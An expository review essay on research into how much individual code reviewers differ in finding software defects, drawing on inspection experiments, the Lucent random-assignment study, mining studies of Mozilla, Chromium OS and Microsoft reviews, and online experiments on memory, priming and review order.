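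All of these patterns are tentative. Carver compared so many kinds of experience, across several documents and methods, that some results will look impressive by chance. Participants also rated their own experience and may have meant different things by it. Years of work are at best a rough guide to who will find the most defects.

### Whether a method narrows the spread

Carver found that prescribed inspection techniques often reduced or reversed the advantage of experience, but could not tell whether they helped inexperienced reviewers, hindered experienced ones, or both. It is therefore unclear from this finding whether a company could use such techniques to bring its weaker reviewers up to the level of its stronger ones.

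Detailed instructions seem to have hindered some of the Brazilian participants. In the most experienced of four groups, people using a checklist found 17.7% of the defects in the parking garage document and 15.6% in the cash machine document, while people using detailed perspective-based instructions found 8.7% and 10.3%. All of them were Portuguese speakers reading documents in English, so the long English instructions may themselves have been a burden.

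Carver then tested the idea that experienced people need fewer instructions in a 2002 graduate class. Experienced testers with brief instructions found 22% of the defects. Inexperienced people found 21% with a step-by-step procedure and 27% without one, though Carver had predicted that the procedure would help them. Removing two outliers brought all three averages to between 21% and 24%. The groups were small, and some students thought the defects were easy enough to find without any technique.

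Even if a technique cancelled out the advantage of experience, it would not necessarily narrow the spread between reviewers. Two developers with ten years' experience can differ greatly in skill, and equalising the average scores of experienced and inexperienced groups would not by itself reduce the differences within each group. Researchers need individual reviewers' scores for each method to measure the effect on the spread.

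The Australian experiment reports standard deviations, and they show no consistent narrowing. The professionals' scores varied most with usage-based reading and equally with the other two methods. Among students, use-case reading had the smallest standard deviation, but it also had the lowest average, and scores near zero have little room to vary. The groups of eight to fourteen people are too small to show whether any of these differences in spread are real.

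The methods did not reliably change the average either. McMeekin and colleagues found no significant difference between the three methods among professionals or students. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) found checklists and ad hoc reading equal in defects found, effort and false reports. The gain at Bosch, which concerned pairs, is therefore an exception among these experiments on code.

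A better test would have the same people use both methods on several comparable pieces of code, with half starting with each method. The NASA experiments came close, but everyone used the usual method first, so any change with the new one could have come from the method, practice or fatigue.

### Students and professionals

Much of Carver's data comes from students, who are easier to recruit than professionals. In the Australian experiment, professionals found an average of 36% of the defects, and students found 20%. Professionals also made fewer false reports, averaging about 0.5 per person compared with more than 1 for students. Both differences were statistically significant.

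The two groups nevertheless overlapped a great deal. The best student and the best professional each found ten of the 14 defects. The averages differed by about 15 points, slightly less than the standard deviation within either group. If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen professional would outscore a randomly chosen student only about 73% of the time.

That best student used a checklist, made no false reports, and spent 78 minutes on the review, 24 minutes longer than any other student using the same method. Ability may explain the result, but so may persistence, since experiments that let people stop whenever they like measure both.

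In comments after the exercise, more than 60% of the professionals pointed out that the code and diagrams lacked documentation, and regarded this as an important defect. Only 17% of the students mentioned it. The professionals also complained that the checklist focused their attention on the program's structure rather than on whether it met business needs, although those who used it found slightly more of the seeded defects than those who didn't.

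Scores varied widely among both students and professionals. In a Maryland graduate class in 1997, they ranged from 7% to 77% on the cash machine document and from 7% to 75% on the parking garage one. NASA professionals' scores on the same two systems in 1995 had somewhat narrower ranges, of 48 and 50 percentage points. The class was not purely a student group, since it included people with industrial experience. Student experiments give some reason to think that a wide spread is normal, but their averages probably understate how many defects professionals find.

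McMeekin and colleagues list several earlier comparisons in which students and professionals performed similarly. One concerned requirements documents, and others concerned tasks such as judging what affects a project's schedule. Whether students are a fair substitute for professionals seems to depend on how much the task draws on experience.

### How far the results carry

The programs in these experiments were tiny compared with working software, at 63 to 365 lines. The participants had not worked on the surrounding system, and they generally had reason to expect defects. The PL/I and FORTRAN of the 1970s and 1980s also allowed different kinds of errors than the languages most programmers use now. The Java experiment is closer to current work, but the professionals in it did not have their usual programming tools, and eight said these would have made the inspection easier.

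Recruitment may have made the spread in scores look smaller or larger than it really is. Volunteers who enjoy finding defects tend to be better than average and perhaps more alike. People who take part as part of a course may differ widely in effort. At a Norwegian university, some students complained of "slave labor" when an inspection exercise took three or four times as long as they had been told. Low scores from such a group would be weak evidence of low ability.

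The averages are especially hard to apply elsewhere. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) found that inspections detected between 8.5% and 92.7% of defects in published results, with a median of 30%. These figures are for whole studies, not individual inspectors, and they depend on the document, the defects and the time available. An average of 36% on one piece of Java therefore can't serve as the detection rate of professional programmers in general.

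The evidence that reviewers differ widely is much stronger than the evidence for any average figure. Studies have found wide differences in reviews of requirements documents and code, in several programming languages, and among both students and professionals. Luck is not a plausible explanation for the gap between the highest and lowest NASA scores. There is only weak evidence that years of experience predict a reviewer's performance, and no reading method has been shown to reduce the differences between reviewers.

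It is less clear how stable the differences are. McMeekin and colleagues tested each person on one piece of code. The NASA developers each inspected four documents, but Carver's list of lowest and highest scores doesn't show whether the same people came top or bottom each time.

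## What working projects show

Most of the inspection experiments tested each person only once or twice, so they don't show whether the same people would do well again. Working projects produce far more reviews per person, on real code and under deadlines. But nobody knows how many defects that code contains, and colleagues usually choose who reviews what, so reviewers face tasks of unequal difficulty. A project at Lucent drew its reviewers at random, which makes comparisons between them much fairer.

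### Random assignment at Lucent

From June 1994 to December 1995, six developers at Lucent wrote a compiler for the programmers of the company's telephone switches. It contained more than 55,000 new lines of C++. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) describe how they varied the 88 inspections of this code during the project. A researcher who had joined the team randomly chose the reviewers for each piece of code from a pool of 11 (the six compiler developers and five people from other projects). The researcher also randomly chose how many people would review the code (one, two or four), whether they would work as one team or two separate teams, and whether the author had to repair the defects found by one team before another began.

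The 233 individual preparation reports amount to about 20 for each of the 11 people in the pool. All of them had worked in the organisation for at least five years, had similar development backgrounds and had received inspection training, though few were highly experienced in C++. The differences between them therefore can't be explained by some being novices and others veterans. The researcher attended 125 of the 130 inspection meetings, partly to make sure nobody added a defect to their preparation form after hearing about it from someone else.

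Drawing reviewers at random gives each of them a similar mix of clean and faulty code over many inspections. The mixes at Lucent were not perfectly matched because authors did not review their own work. One author wrote 35 of the 88 pieces of code, and inspectors found the fewest defects in that author's work. That author reviewed only other people's code, which had more defects to find.

### How much the choice of reviewer mattered

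In their later analysis, Porter and colleagues used regression, which estimates how the number of defects found changes with one factor while the others stay the same. They chose a Poisson model, a form of regression suited to counts because it never predicts a negative number. They arrived at the final model as follows:

1. They began with the changes to the inspection process, the size of the code, its author, its function within the compiler, the phase of the project, and a yes-or-no variable for the presence of each reviewer, labelled A to K.
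2. They applied stepwise selection, a procedure that adds or drops one factor at a time according to how much the fit improves. This left six reviewers and nearly all the other factors, which was too many to interpret.
3. They demanded a larger improvement for each factor. Only the phase of the project, code size and reviewers B and F remained.
4. They replaced the phase with the function of the code. The two overlapped, because the team wrote some parts of the compiler before others, and function was easier to interpret.

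The researchers then added the process changes back to compare their influence. The sum of squares in the table below measures how much of the variation in defect counts each factor explains.

| Factor | Sum of squares | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Code size | 59.63 | 16% |
| Function of the code | 43.76 | 12% |
| Presence of reviewer F | 34.67 | 9% |
| Presence of reviewer B | 32.60 | 9% |
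| Repair between two inspections | 4.01 | 1% |
| Team size | 2.65 | 1% |
| One team or two | 1.12 | 0.3% |
| Unexplained | 192.11 | 52% |

The presence of B and F accounted for about 18% of the variation, compared with 2% for all the process changes together. These shares are approximate because the researchers calculated each factor's contribution after allowing for all the others, and when factors overlap, contributions calculated this way do not add up exactly to the total.

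This 18% concerns differences between inspections, not how much of the spread among reviewers comes from skill. It also depends on how often B and F took part, since even a brilliant reviewer who attended every inspection would explain none of the variation between them. The figure covers only two of the 11 reviewers. Porter and colleagues warn that the factors they left out may still be important, so the whole pool may have accounted for more.

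However, picking the two most influential reviewers after looking at the data exaggerates their influence. If no reviewer had made any difference, the two who looked most influential would still typically have accounted for 4 or 5% of the variation, which is well below the actual figure. The probability of an effect as large as B's arising by chance was 0.0007, and for F it was 0.0005. Both remain below 0.01 when multiplied by 11 to allow for the number of candidates. Chance probably inflated the two effects but is unlikely to explain them entirely.

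B and F also remained in separate models of the 233 preparation reports and the 130 meetings. This suggests that both people made a difference when reading alone as well as in discussion, though it isn't independent confirmation, because the data came from the same inspections. Porter and colleagues concluded that a project could improve its inspections by selecting the right reviewers, and by studying the best reviewers' backgrounds and how they read code.

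These two may have stood out for reasons other than skill. Both belonged to the team building the compiler, so they knew the surrounding code better than the five outsiders did. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, since the other four developers on the team had the same advantage and do not appear in the final model. One of the two may also have written the 35 relatively clean pieces, and so have reviewed more faulty code than the others. The model adjusts for this only partly, by accounting for the function of the code.

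About half of the variation remained unexplained. Some of it must be luck, because each inspection found so few defects that chance alone would make the counts differ a lot. The inspections found a median of 12 defects per thousand lines, and an average piece of code had about 300 lines, so a typical inspection found three or four.

### How the reviewers differed

The reviewers who found few defects did so for different reasons. H and I raised few issues of any kind. J and K raised many, but most were rejected at the meetings. E and G also raised many, but most turned out to be "soft maintenance", such as adding comments or enforcing coding standards. The compiler's own developers generally raised more issues than the outsiders, and a very high proportion of their issues concerned maintenance. Porter and colleagues suggest that these developers, who wrote the program, may have cared more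 about how easy it would be to maintain in the long term. Only F among them found almost as many true defects as maintenance issues.

A manager who judged these reviewers by the number of comments they wrote would rate J and K highly and might overlook F. Overall, only 13% of the issues that reviewers wrote down during preparation were true defects. Low defect counts also don't necessarily mean low ability. E and G may have been capable of finding more defects but focused on readability, since nobody had told them what to concentrate on.

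Preparation time accounted for only about 7% of the variation in defects found (a correlation of 0.26). Even this may overstate how much extra time helps, because faulty code gives reviewers more defects to write up, which takes time. Porter and colleagues left preparation time out of their models for this reason. Reviewers reported their own hours, but earlier studies in the same organisation found that such reports were generally within 20% of the observed time.

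All these figures count defects found, not the share of existing defects found. Capture–recapture could not estimate the total number of defects, because reviewers often found none in common. A median of 30% of an inspection's defects first came up during the meeting, and the preparation reports don't show who found them. The study also covered only one project, with one language and 11 regular reviewers. It gives good evidence that the choice of reviewer can matter more than how the inspection is organised, but it can't show how widely professional programmers in general differ.

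### Two reviewers or four

Inspections by four people took significantly more effort than inspections by two but found no more defects. Both did better than inspections by a single reviewer. Splitting four people into two pairs did not help, nor did having two people inspect separately instead of as a team.

The result for four people is puzzling because each of them found about as many defects during preparation as each member of a pair did, and they seldom found the same ones, so their combined total should have been higher. Porter and colleagues noticed that larger teams discarded more issues at the meeting, and suspected that some of these were true defects. They also considered that few defects may have been left to find. The experiment may also have missed a real advantage of larger teams. It included 26 inspections by a single team of two and 13 by a single team of four, and the number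 of defects varied so much between pieces of code that only a large difference would have shown up clearly.

The evidence against working alone is limited. Only seven inspections used a single reviewer and no second team, and the researchers stopped assigning this arrangement after the first few months because it found so few defects. The code from those months generally yielded more defects than later code, so cleaner code does not explain the low counts. But none of the seven inspections included reviewer F, who was very good, and this may partly explain them. In the regression, which accounted for the code and for reviewers B and F, team size made no significant difference.

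These results suggest that a company with limited time may gain less from adding a third and fourth reviewer to an inspection than from choosing the first two carefully. Two may not be the right number elsewhere, because the value of another reviewer depends on what the others miss.

### What counts as a failed review

Few companies would let researchers assign reviewers at random, so most evidence from working projects comes from the records that review tools and bug trackers keep automatically. These records cover thousands of reviews, but researchers have to decide afterwards which reviews failed.

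Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, in *Investigating Code Review Quality*, examined 28,127 reviews by 469 people at Mozilla, the open-source project behind the Firefox browser. The reviewed changes entered the main code in 2013. To find reviews that had missed a bug, the researchers used the SZZ algorithm, which traces bug fixes back to earlier changes, much as Yang and colleagues did. The algorithm attributes a bug to a change only if the change predates the bug report.

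By this measure, 54% of the reviews missed at least one bug, and the figure was almost the same in the three largest parts of the project. In a manual check of 429 of the algorithm's candidates, 9% involved only formatting, comments or blank lines. A more serious problem is that Mozilla's tracker listed requests for new features alongside bugs, and the researchers had to treat both as bugs. A review of a faultless change could therefore count as having missed a bug if someone later rewrote part of the change to add a feature.

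The 54% figure excludes the bugs that reviewers caught, so even with perfect tracing it would not be the share of bugs they missed. Under this measure, a reviewer who finds nine of the ten defects in a change has failed just as much as one who finds none.

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, compared reviews that caught security defects with reviews that missed them in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. They used what medical researchers call a case-control study, which looks for differences between the histories of a group with an outcome and a group without it. To find reviews that caught a defect, they searched the comments in 404,878 reviews for 105 words such as "overflow", "race" and "attack". Two of them independently read the 1,337 most promising comments, and they confirmed 516 reviews in which someone had caught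 a vulnerability. To find reviews that missed one, they traced 239 security defects that people had fixed later back to 374 changes that reviewers had approved.

The successes make up 58% of the combined 890 reviews, but this is not a detection rate either, because the researchers collected the two groups in different ways and a different list of search words would have changed the proportion. The design can still show whether the circumstances of the two groups differed.

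In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015) measured the share of a reviewer's comments at Microsoft that the change's author considered useful, rather than the defects that escaped review. Like the share of reports that are correct, this measure ignores missed defects. A reviewer who makes one helpful remark about a variable name and misses a serious vulnerability scores 100%. The two-page paper doesn't state how many reviews or comments it covers.

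The paper's title rests largely on the finding that only about 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect, while at least half concerned how easy the code would be to maintain. According to the Entropic Thoughts post, the 15% figure does not show what share of defects reviewers detect. Its analogy is that only about 15% of smokers get lung cancer, but smoking causes more than 80% of lung cancers. Similarly, two reviewers might each write 20 comments, three of which identify defects. If one reviewed code with three defects and the other reviewed code with 30, their detection rates would be 100% and 10%.

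The post also argues that if reviews had four comments on average, more than half of them would include a comment about a defect. The share would be about 48% if every review had four comments and each comment had an independent 15% chance of concerning a defect. The argument still holds, since it is hard to claim that a process doesn't find bugs when it flags a possible defect in nearly half of all changes. But it doesn't show that detection rates at Microsoft were high, because nobody counted the defects that reviewers missed.

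### Experience and familiarity

At Mozilla, reviewers who had completed more reviews were slightly less likely to approve a change that later needed a fix. If the published coefficients refer to natural logarithms, reviewers with ten times as many past reviews were about 3 percentage points less likely to miss a bug across the whole project, and about 9 points less likely in Firefox for Android. By comparison, a change with ten times as many lines was about 23 points more likely to contain a missed bug. The models, which also included the size and urgency of the change, explained only 12 to 17% of the variation.

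In Chromium OS, by contrast, people who had done more reviews were more likely to miss a vulnerability. Paul and colleagues were surprised by this and offered three possible reasons. Frequent reviewers may become tired and less careful, they may have less time for each review, or finding vulnerabilities may require special skills that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach. The study can't distinguish between these. Timing could also explain the result, because everyone's count of past reviews rises over time and the 18 attributes in the analysis did not include the date. If the missed vulnerabilities came from later years on average than the caught ones, their reviewers would seem more experienced for that reason alone.

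The findings from the two projects may be compatible. Many of Mozilla's changes had no bug to find, so experienced reviewers may have had fewer failures because they received cleaner changes. Every change in the Chromium OS data contained a vulnerability, so whether reviewers caught it is a more direct test of detection. Finding vulnerabilities may also require different skills from finding other bugs. A person who has approved hundreds of changes to a browser's menus has practised spotting broken menus but has had little practice in thinking like an attacker.

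Familiarity with the code was a more consistent advantage. Chromium OS reviewers were more likely to catch a vulnerability if they had taken part in a large share of the file's earlier reviews. They also did better when they and the author had often reviewed each other's work. At Microsoft, authors found 33% of comments useful when the reviewer was new to the code under review. The figure rose to about 67% when reviewers saw the code for the third time, and reached the project's long-term average by the fourth.

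These figures seem to show fast learning, but they may also reflect who gets asked again. If code authors stop inviting people whose comments don't help, those who return for a third review will have been better from the start. Measuring learning would require following the same people from their first review to their fourth, and Czerwonka and colleagues don't state whether they did this. The Mozilla data give less support to the idea that familiarity with the code helps reviewers. In Firefox for Android, reviewers who had done more reviews of that module missed bugs slightly more often, after allowing for their total number of reviews. This measure was dropped from the other Mozilla models because it overlapped too much with general experience or added too little.

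### Workload and the number of people

Mozilla reviewers with more requests waiting were more likely to miss bugs, in the project as a whole and in each of its three largest parts. Under the same assumption about logarithms, a queue of nine requests was associated with a higher failure rate than an empty queue, by 4 points across the project and 10 points in Firefox for Android. Kononenko and colleagues recommended making queues visible so that projects could spread the work more evenly.

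The other two studies provide less evidence about workload. Paul and colleagues did not measure how much work reviewers had at the time. They found that reviewers were more likely to identify vulnerabilities in reviews that took longer, but they measured the time from the start of the review to its end, and a change may spend much of that time waiting. Czerwonka and colleagues cite an average of six hours a week spent on reviewing but do not relate it to the quality of the reviews.

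The number of people involved had no consistent effect. In Chromium OS, having more reviewers made no significant difference to whether anyone caught the vulnerability. At Mozilla, bugs were less likely to slip through when more developers joined the discussion, but in three of the four data sets they were more likely to slip through when more people were on the list to receive updates. People join that list for various reasons, such as having reported the bug or wanting to follow it, so a long list may indicate a troublesome problem rather than careful scrutiny.

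Another result from Mozilla supports the same conclusion. In two of the four data sets, changes on which the reviewer had written more comments were more likely to contain a missed bug. This is probably because difficult or badly written changes get more comments and also contain more bugs, rather than because commenting makes reviewers overlook things.

### Why strong reviewers can look weak

Review records can't isolate reviewers' skill because projects do not assign changes at random. Mozilla encourages reviewers to pass a change on to anyone better able to judge it. Changes to its core infrastructure also need a "super review" from one of about 30 highly experienced people. These rules send the most difficult code to the strongest reviewers.

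Suppose that a strong reviewer finds 60% of defects and a weaker one finds 40%. Complex changes contain four defects each and routine changes contain one. The average number of defects that each reviewer would let through per change is then as follows:

| | Complex changes | Routine changes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong reviewer | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Weaker reviewer | 2.4 | 0.6 |

The strong reviewer lets through a third fewer defects than the weaker one on both complex and routine changes. But if the strong reviewer gets all the complex changes and the weaker one gets all the routine changes, the project's records will contain only the figures 1.6 for the strong reviewer and 0.6 for the weaker one, and the strong reviewer will seem almost three times as bad.

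Researchers try to correct for this by comparing changes of similar size, urgency and so on. This works only to the extent that these measures capture difficulty, and much of what makes a defect hard to see has little to do with size. In the Chromium OS data, reviewers had caught 89% of the vulnerabilities involving badly synchronised processes, but only 11% of those involving unchecked input and 5% of those in which a program used memory or another resource after releasing it. The exact percentages are unreliable, partly because the search words included "race" and "deadlock" but nothing as direct for unchecked input. Still, Paul and colleagues give the plausible explanation that a reviewer can spot an unsafe function in a few lines, but has to understand much more of the program to notice that a resource is no longer available.

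Some changes at Mozilla received a super review, an additional review by an experienced reviewer. These changes were 12 to 18 percentage points less likely to contain a missed bug, both in the project as a whole and in its core module, even though they affected riskier code. This is some evidence that experienced reviewers help, but the difference could also come from having an additional review, or from developers taking more care because they knew it was coming.

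Selection can also distort the findings about workload, because good reviewers attract more requests and so have longer queues. If these reviewers are better at finding bugs than their experience alone would suggest, the Mozilla figures understate the harm of a long queue. The figures may overstate it if the same reviewers also get the hardest changes.

Busy files create a similar problem. A file that people change every week has more authors, more reviewers and more opportunities for mistakes than one that nobody changes. Vulnerabilities in Chromium OS were more likely to escape review in files with a long history of changes. Paul and colleagues also cite Meneely and Williams, who found that files with too many authors were more likely to be vulnerable. The activity in a file could account for both its additional reviewers and its vulnerabilities, so a simple comparison might wrongly suggest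 that the reviewers cause the vulnerabilities.

Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, tested how much such comparisons can be trusted. They repeated an influential analysis by McIntosh and colleagues of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and applied the same method to Google's Chrome browser. They tried to predict how many defects would emerge in each directory of the code after a release. The review measures included the reviewers' past work on the code, the length of discussions, and the number of reviews faster than 200 lines an hour.

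These measures added almost nothing once the analysis included ordinary facts about the code, such as its size, number of authors and earlier defects. For one release of Qt, the model explained 62% of the variation with the review measures and 61% without them. For the next release, the figures were 66% and 64%. The results were also unstable. The typical length of discussion was one of the more influential factors in Qt but made no significant difference in Chrome.

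Krutauz and colleagues then used a Bayesian network, a statistical model that maps which measures depend directly on which others, and found no direct link between the review measures and later defects. For example, changes that nobody had discussed tended to be in files that had already had many defects, and those files went on to have more. Someone who looked only at discussion and later defects might blame the lack of discussion for those defects.

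The choice of reviewer may still make a difference. The analysis combined all the reviews in a directory, so differences between reviewers may have averaged out. It also counted only the defects that remained after review, not how many there had been before. A directory with excellent reviewers and very faulty code could therefore have the same count as one with careless reviewers and good code.

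Records also leave out defects that escaped review and have not been discovered. Popular parts of a program get more use and more attention from security researchers, so the people who review them will appear to miss more defects. Adding more reviews does not remove any of these biases. Researchers have to control who reviews what, either by drawing reviewers at random, as at Lucent, or by giving several people the same change.

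## Experiments on reviewing code changes

Since about 2017, researchers have run online experiments in which many developers review the same code change. Participants open a web page that resembles an ordinary review tool, with the old code beside the new, and comment on lines they think are faulty. The researchers planted most of the bugs.

### Working memory and three code changes

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli tested whether people with better working memory find more defects. Working memory holds information briefly while a person uses it. A reviewer may need it to compare a function call with a definition several screens away, so it should help most with delocalised defects, which involve code in several places.

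Fifty people completed the experiment, in a median of 84 minutes. Forty-six were professionals, and 32 reviewed code at least once a week. They reviewed three changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor to which none of them had contributed. Everyone reviewed the small change first, then the two larger ones in random order. The researchers asked for correctness defects only and set no time limit.

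| Change | Lines shown | Defects | Delocalised defects | Average found | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 3 | 1 | 1.76 (59%) | 1.13 |
| Large, A | 490 | 9 | 2 | 3.16 (35%) | 2.09 |
| Large, B | 233 | 10 | 3 | 3.50 (35%) | 2.23 |

At the end, 45 of the participants took a memory test. In each of ten series, they briefly saw three to seven letters, one at a time, and solved a simple arithmetic problem between letters. They then tried to recall the letters and earned one point for each correct one. Scores ranged from 17 to the maximum of 50, with a median of 45. So many people scored near the top that the test could barely distinguish between those with the best memories.

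Baum and colleagues measured the association between memory scores and defects found using Kendall's correlation, which compares people in pairs and runs from −1 to 1. The correlation was 0.24 for delocalised defects, which was statistically significant, and −0.01 for all other defects. If there were no ties, a correlation of 0.24 would mean that the person with the better memory score found more delocalised defects in 62% of pairs and fewer in 38%. A high memory score seemed necessary for finding many delocalised defects, but plenty of people with high scores found few.

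These correlations combine all three changes, so they don't show whether memory mattered for the small change alone. If large changes overload people's memory, the performance of people with lower memory scores should drop more when they move from a small change to a large one. Baum and colleagues checked for this and found nothing close to a significant difference.

Memory scores were still associated with the number of delocalised defects found when a regression accounted for reviewing time, how often people reviewed code at work, and where they took part. Participants with a memory score one standard deviation higher found, on average, about 0.6 more of the six delocalised defects. Fifteen participants worked in a quiet room at one company and the rest took part online. The company's developers found more delocalised defects despite having somewhat lower memory scores, so ignoring the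 setting would understate the association. Tiredness may have led the study to overstate it. People who had worked fewer hours that day tended to remember more letters, and the memory test came after three demanding reviews.

### How far apart the reviewers were

On each large change, reviewers' detection rates had a standard deviation of 22 or 23 percentage points. Chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of 15 or 16 points among equally good reviewers. Removing that variance leaves a true standard deviation of 17 or 18 points, compared with roughly 13 for the professionals in the Australian inspection experiment.

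Because everyone reviewed three changes, this can also be checked without assuming that finding a defect is like a coin toss. The article doesn't give the correlation between people's scores on different changes, but it can be estimated from other published figures. The fit of the regression implies that total scores, out of 22 defects, had a standard deviation of about 4.4. If scores on the three changes had been uncorrelated, the standard deviation would have been only √(1.13² + 2.09² + 2.23²), or 3.3. The difference corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.48 between changes, and a true standard deviation of about 16 points on the large changes.

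However, the three reviews took place in one sitting, so a reviewer having a bad day would have scored lower on all three. The estimate is also imprecise. Baum and colleagues analysed defects found per hour separately for three groups of 18, 18 and 14 people. The reviewer and the code change together accounted for about 80% of the variation in one group, 48% in another and only 6% in the third.

Two of the changes contained the same type of mistake, a function call with its arguments in the wrong order, so each participant's results can be compared across the two. Thirty-eight of the 50 participants (76%) found this mistake in the small change, while 19 (38%) and 16 (32%) found the two examples in change A. The article gives the number of finders only for these three defects. Of the 38 people who found the mistake in the small change, 18 also found the first example in change A, compared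 with only one of the 12 who missed it. A gap this large would occur by chance in only about one in fifty experiments.

Working programmers may differ more than these figures suggest. Ninety-two people submitted a review of the small change, but only 50 finished the experiment. Those who dropped out during the larger reviews had less reviewing practice, on average, and had done worse on the small change.

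### A colleague's comment

A reviewer can miss a bug because the code is hard to understand or because they don't think to look for that kind of bug. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) asked 85 developers to review one of two short changes, each with three bugs. About half of them saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one bug. The researchers counted how many developers found another bug of the same type and how many found a bug of a different type.

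In the first change, the comment was about a null value, meaning that an expected object is missing, which can crash the program. In the second, it was about a special case in which the program returned the wrong result.

| Bug still to be found | Without the comment | With the comment |
|---|---|---|
| First change: another null value | 2 of 17 (12%) | 13 of 21 (62%) |
| First change: special case | 14 of 17 (82%) | 14 of 21 (67%) |
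| Second change: another special case | 8 of 25 (32%) | 10 of 22 (45%) |
| Second change: null value | 16 of 25 (64%) | 13 of 22 (59%) |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. The article describes people who saw the comment as 12 times more likely to find the bug, but 12 is the odds ratio, and the share who found the bug rose about fivefold. With so few participants, the odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 68.

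Most developers could evidently recognise the missing null check once reminded to look for it. Several who missed it said they generally don't check for null values because they expect other code to do so. A low detection rate for this bug therefore reflects what reviewers look for more than how well they understand code. In the second change, where the null value was not a parameter passed in by other code, most developers found the bug without a reminder.

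The researchers also tested whether people who had found one bug were more likely to find a second, and saw no significant effect. This result is consistent with the evidence for lasting differences in skill. If true detection rates had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, as in the jEdit experiment, the correlation between finding one bug and finding another would be only about 0.10. With 85 people, a correlation has to be at least about 0.21 to be statistically significant.

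### Tests first, and smaller changes

Many code changes include tests, which are short programs that check whether the main code works. Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Driven Code Review*, examined whether reading the tests first helps. Ninety-two developers completed 154 reviews of two changes to JPacman, a small open-source game, with four bugs in one change and five in the other. (The article's breakdown by condition adds up to 182 reviews, so the group sizes are uncertain.) The article gives the average share of bugs found, not how many people found each one:

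| What reviewers saw first | Bugs found in main code | Bugs found in tests | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 28% | 40% | 7 min 11 s |
| Main code | 33% | 17% | 6 min 27 s |
| Main code only, no tests | 28% | – | 5 min 29 s |

Reviewers found more bugs in the tests when they reviewed the tests first, but the order made no significant difference to how many bugs they found in the main code. They seem to have given more attention to whatever they saw first. Those who began with the tests noticed fewer maintainability problems in the main code, 8% compared with 21%.

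Spadini and colleagues checked for variation between reviewers in the test-first experiment and found "little to none". This is evidence against large differences in skill, because most participants reviewed both changes. But the researchers used the check only to choose a statistical model and published no estimate of the variation. If reviewers' true rates of finding bugs had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, and each change had three bugs in its main code, an experiment of this size would have roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting the differences.

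di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2018), in *The Effects of Change Decomposition on Code Review*, gave 28 people a change of about 100 lines to the same game. Twelve were software developers and the others were master's or doctoral students. Half received a new feature and a reorganisation of existing code in one pull request, and half received them in two. Splitting the change reduced false reports from six to one but made no significant difference to the number of defects found.

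The change contained three planted defects. The article doesn't list individual scores, but its totals and standard deviations are consistent with four people finding none, twelve finding one, eleven finding two and one finding all three. It is less clear how many people found each defect, because a table of timings covers 22 people for a "first" defect and 12 for a "second", and these labels may refer to particular defects or to the order in which each person found them. Only one person found the third.

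These scores are weak evidence about differences in skill. If all three defects were equally hard, luck alone would produce a slightly wider spread than this among identical reviewers. If one defect was easy and another nearly impossible, as the timings may suggest, luck would produce a narrower spread, and differences in skill could explain some of the rest.

### What might explain the differences

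Baum and colleagues provide the most complete comparison of possible explanations. The table shows Kendall's correlation between several characteristics and the number of defects found.

| Characteristic | All defects | Delocalised defects |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Taking part at the company | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Years of professional experience | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Height of the screen | 0.21 | 0.22 |
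| How often the person reviews code | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| How often the person programs | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Working memory | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Java experience | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Time spent reviewing has the strongest association with the number of defects found. In the regression, each additional 15 minutes was associated with about one more defect out of 22. As at Lucent, this may be partly because writing up defects takes time. But participants spent an average of 30 minutes on their first large review and found 3.7 defects, then spent 21 minutes on their second and found 3.0. Some of the difference between reviewers probably reflects how long they were willing to continue, as in the inspection experiments without time limits.

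Review time was a less consistent predictor in other experiments. In the experiment with comments, it significantly predicted the detection of only one of the four bugs. In the test-first experiment, it predicted bugs found in tests but not those found in the main code.

The evidence that experience helps reviewers find defects is no stronger than in the older inspection experiments. People with more years of professional work found somewhat more defects in jEdit, but years of experience did not significantly predict detection of any of the four bugs in the experiment with comments, or of bugs overall in the test-first experiment. Frequency of reviewing was a slightly better predictor. Frequent reviewers found more delocalised defects in jEdit and were more likely to find a particular one of the four bugs in the experiment with comments. They may improve through practice, or teams may send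 more reviews to people who are already good at them.

The correlation for screen height may not be causal. A taller screen may help a reviewer compare distant lines, but the company's developers tended to have taller screens and also found more defects, possibly for other reasons. The same problem affects every row of the table, because the researchers could not randomly assign experience or memory.

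Part of the difference comes from the order in which reviewers see the files. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) gave 106 developers a five-file change with two bugs, one in the first file and one in the last. Swapping the two files made no difference to how often developers found one of the bugs. For the other, a mishandled special case, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last. If half of the reviewers would have found the bug in the first file, only about a quarter would have found it in the last. Participants also kept the first and last files on screen for significantly different lengths of time. A reviewer who reads all five files with equal care may therefore find more defects than an equally knowledgeable colleague who tires after three.

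Eye trackers measure attention more directly. According to di Biase and colleagues, Uwano and colleagues observed in 2006 that reviewers often read through the whole code before examining individual lines, and that those who cut this first reading short took longer to find defects. Sharif and colleagues found something similar in 2012. Both findings concern speed, not the share of defects found, and a thorough first reading may just be a habit of better programmers. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (Alebachew and Brown, 2024) describes a larger study of 207 people who were trying to understand code, not find bugs in it. Novices fixed their eyes on the code more often and for longer than experts. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) concluded only that programming experience "might influence" where reviewers direct their attention. More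 recent work, such as *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), has used eye tracking on code labelled as AI-written.

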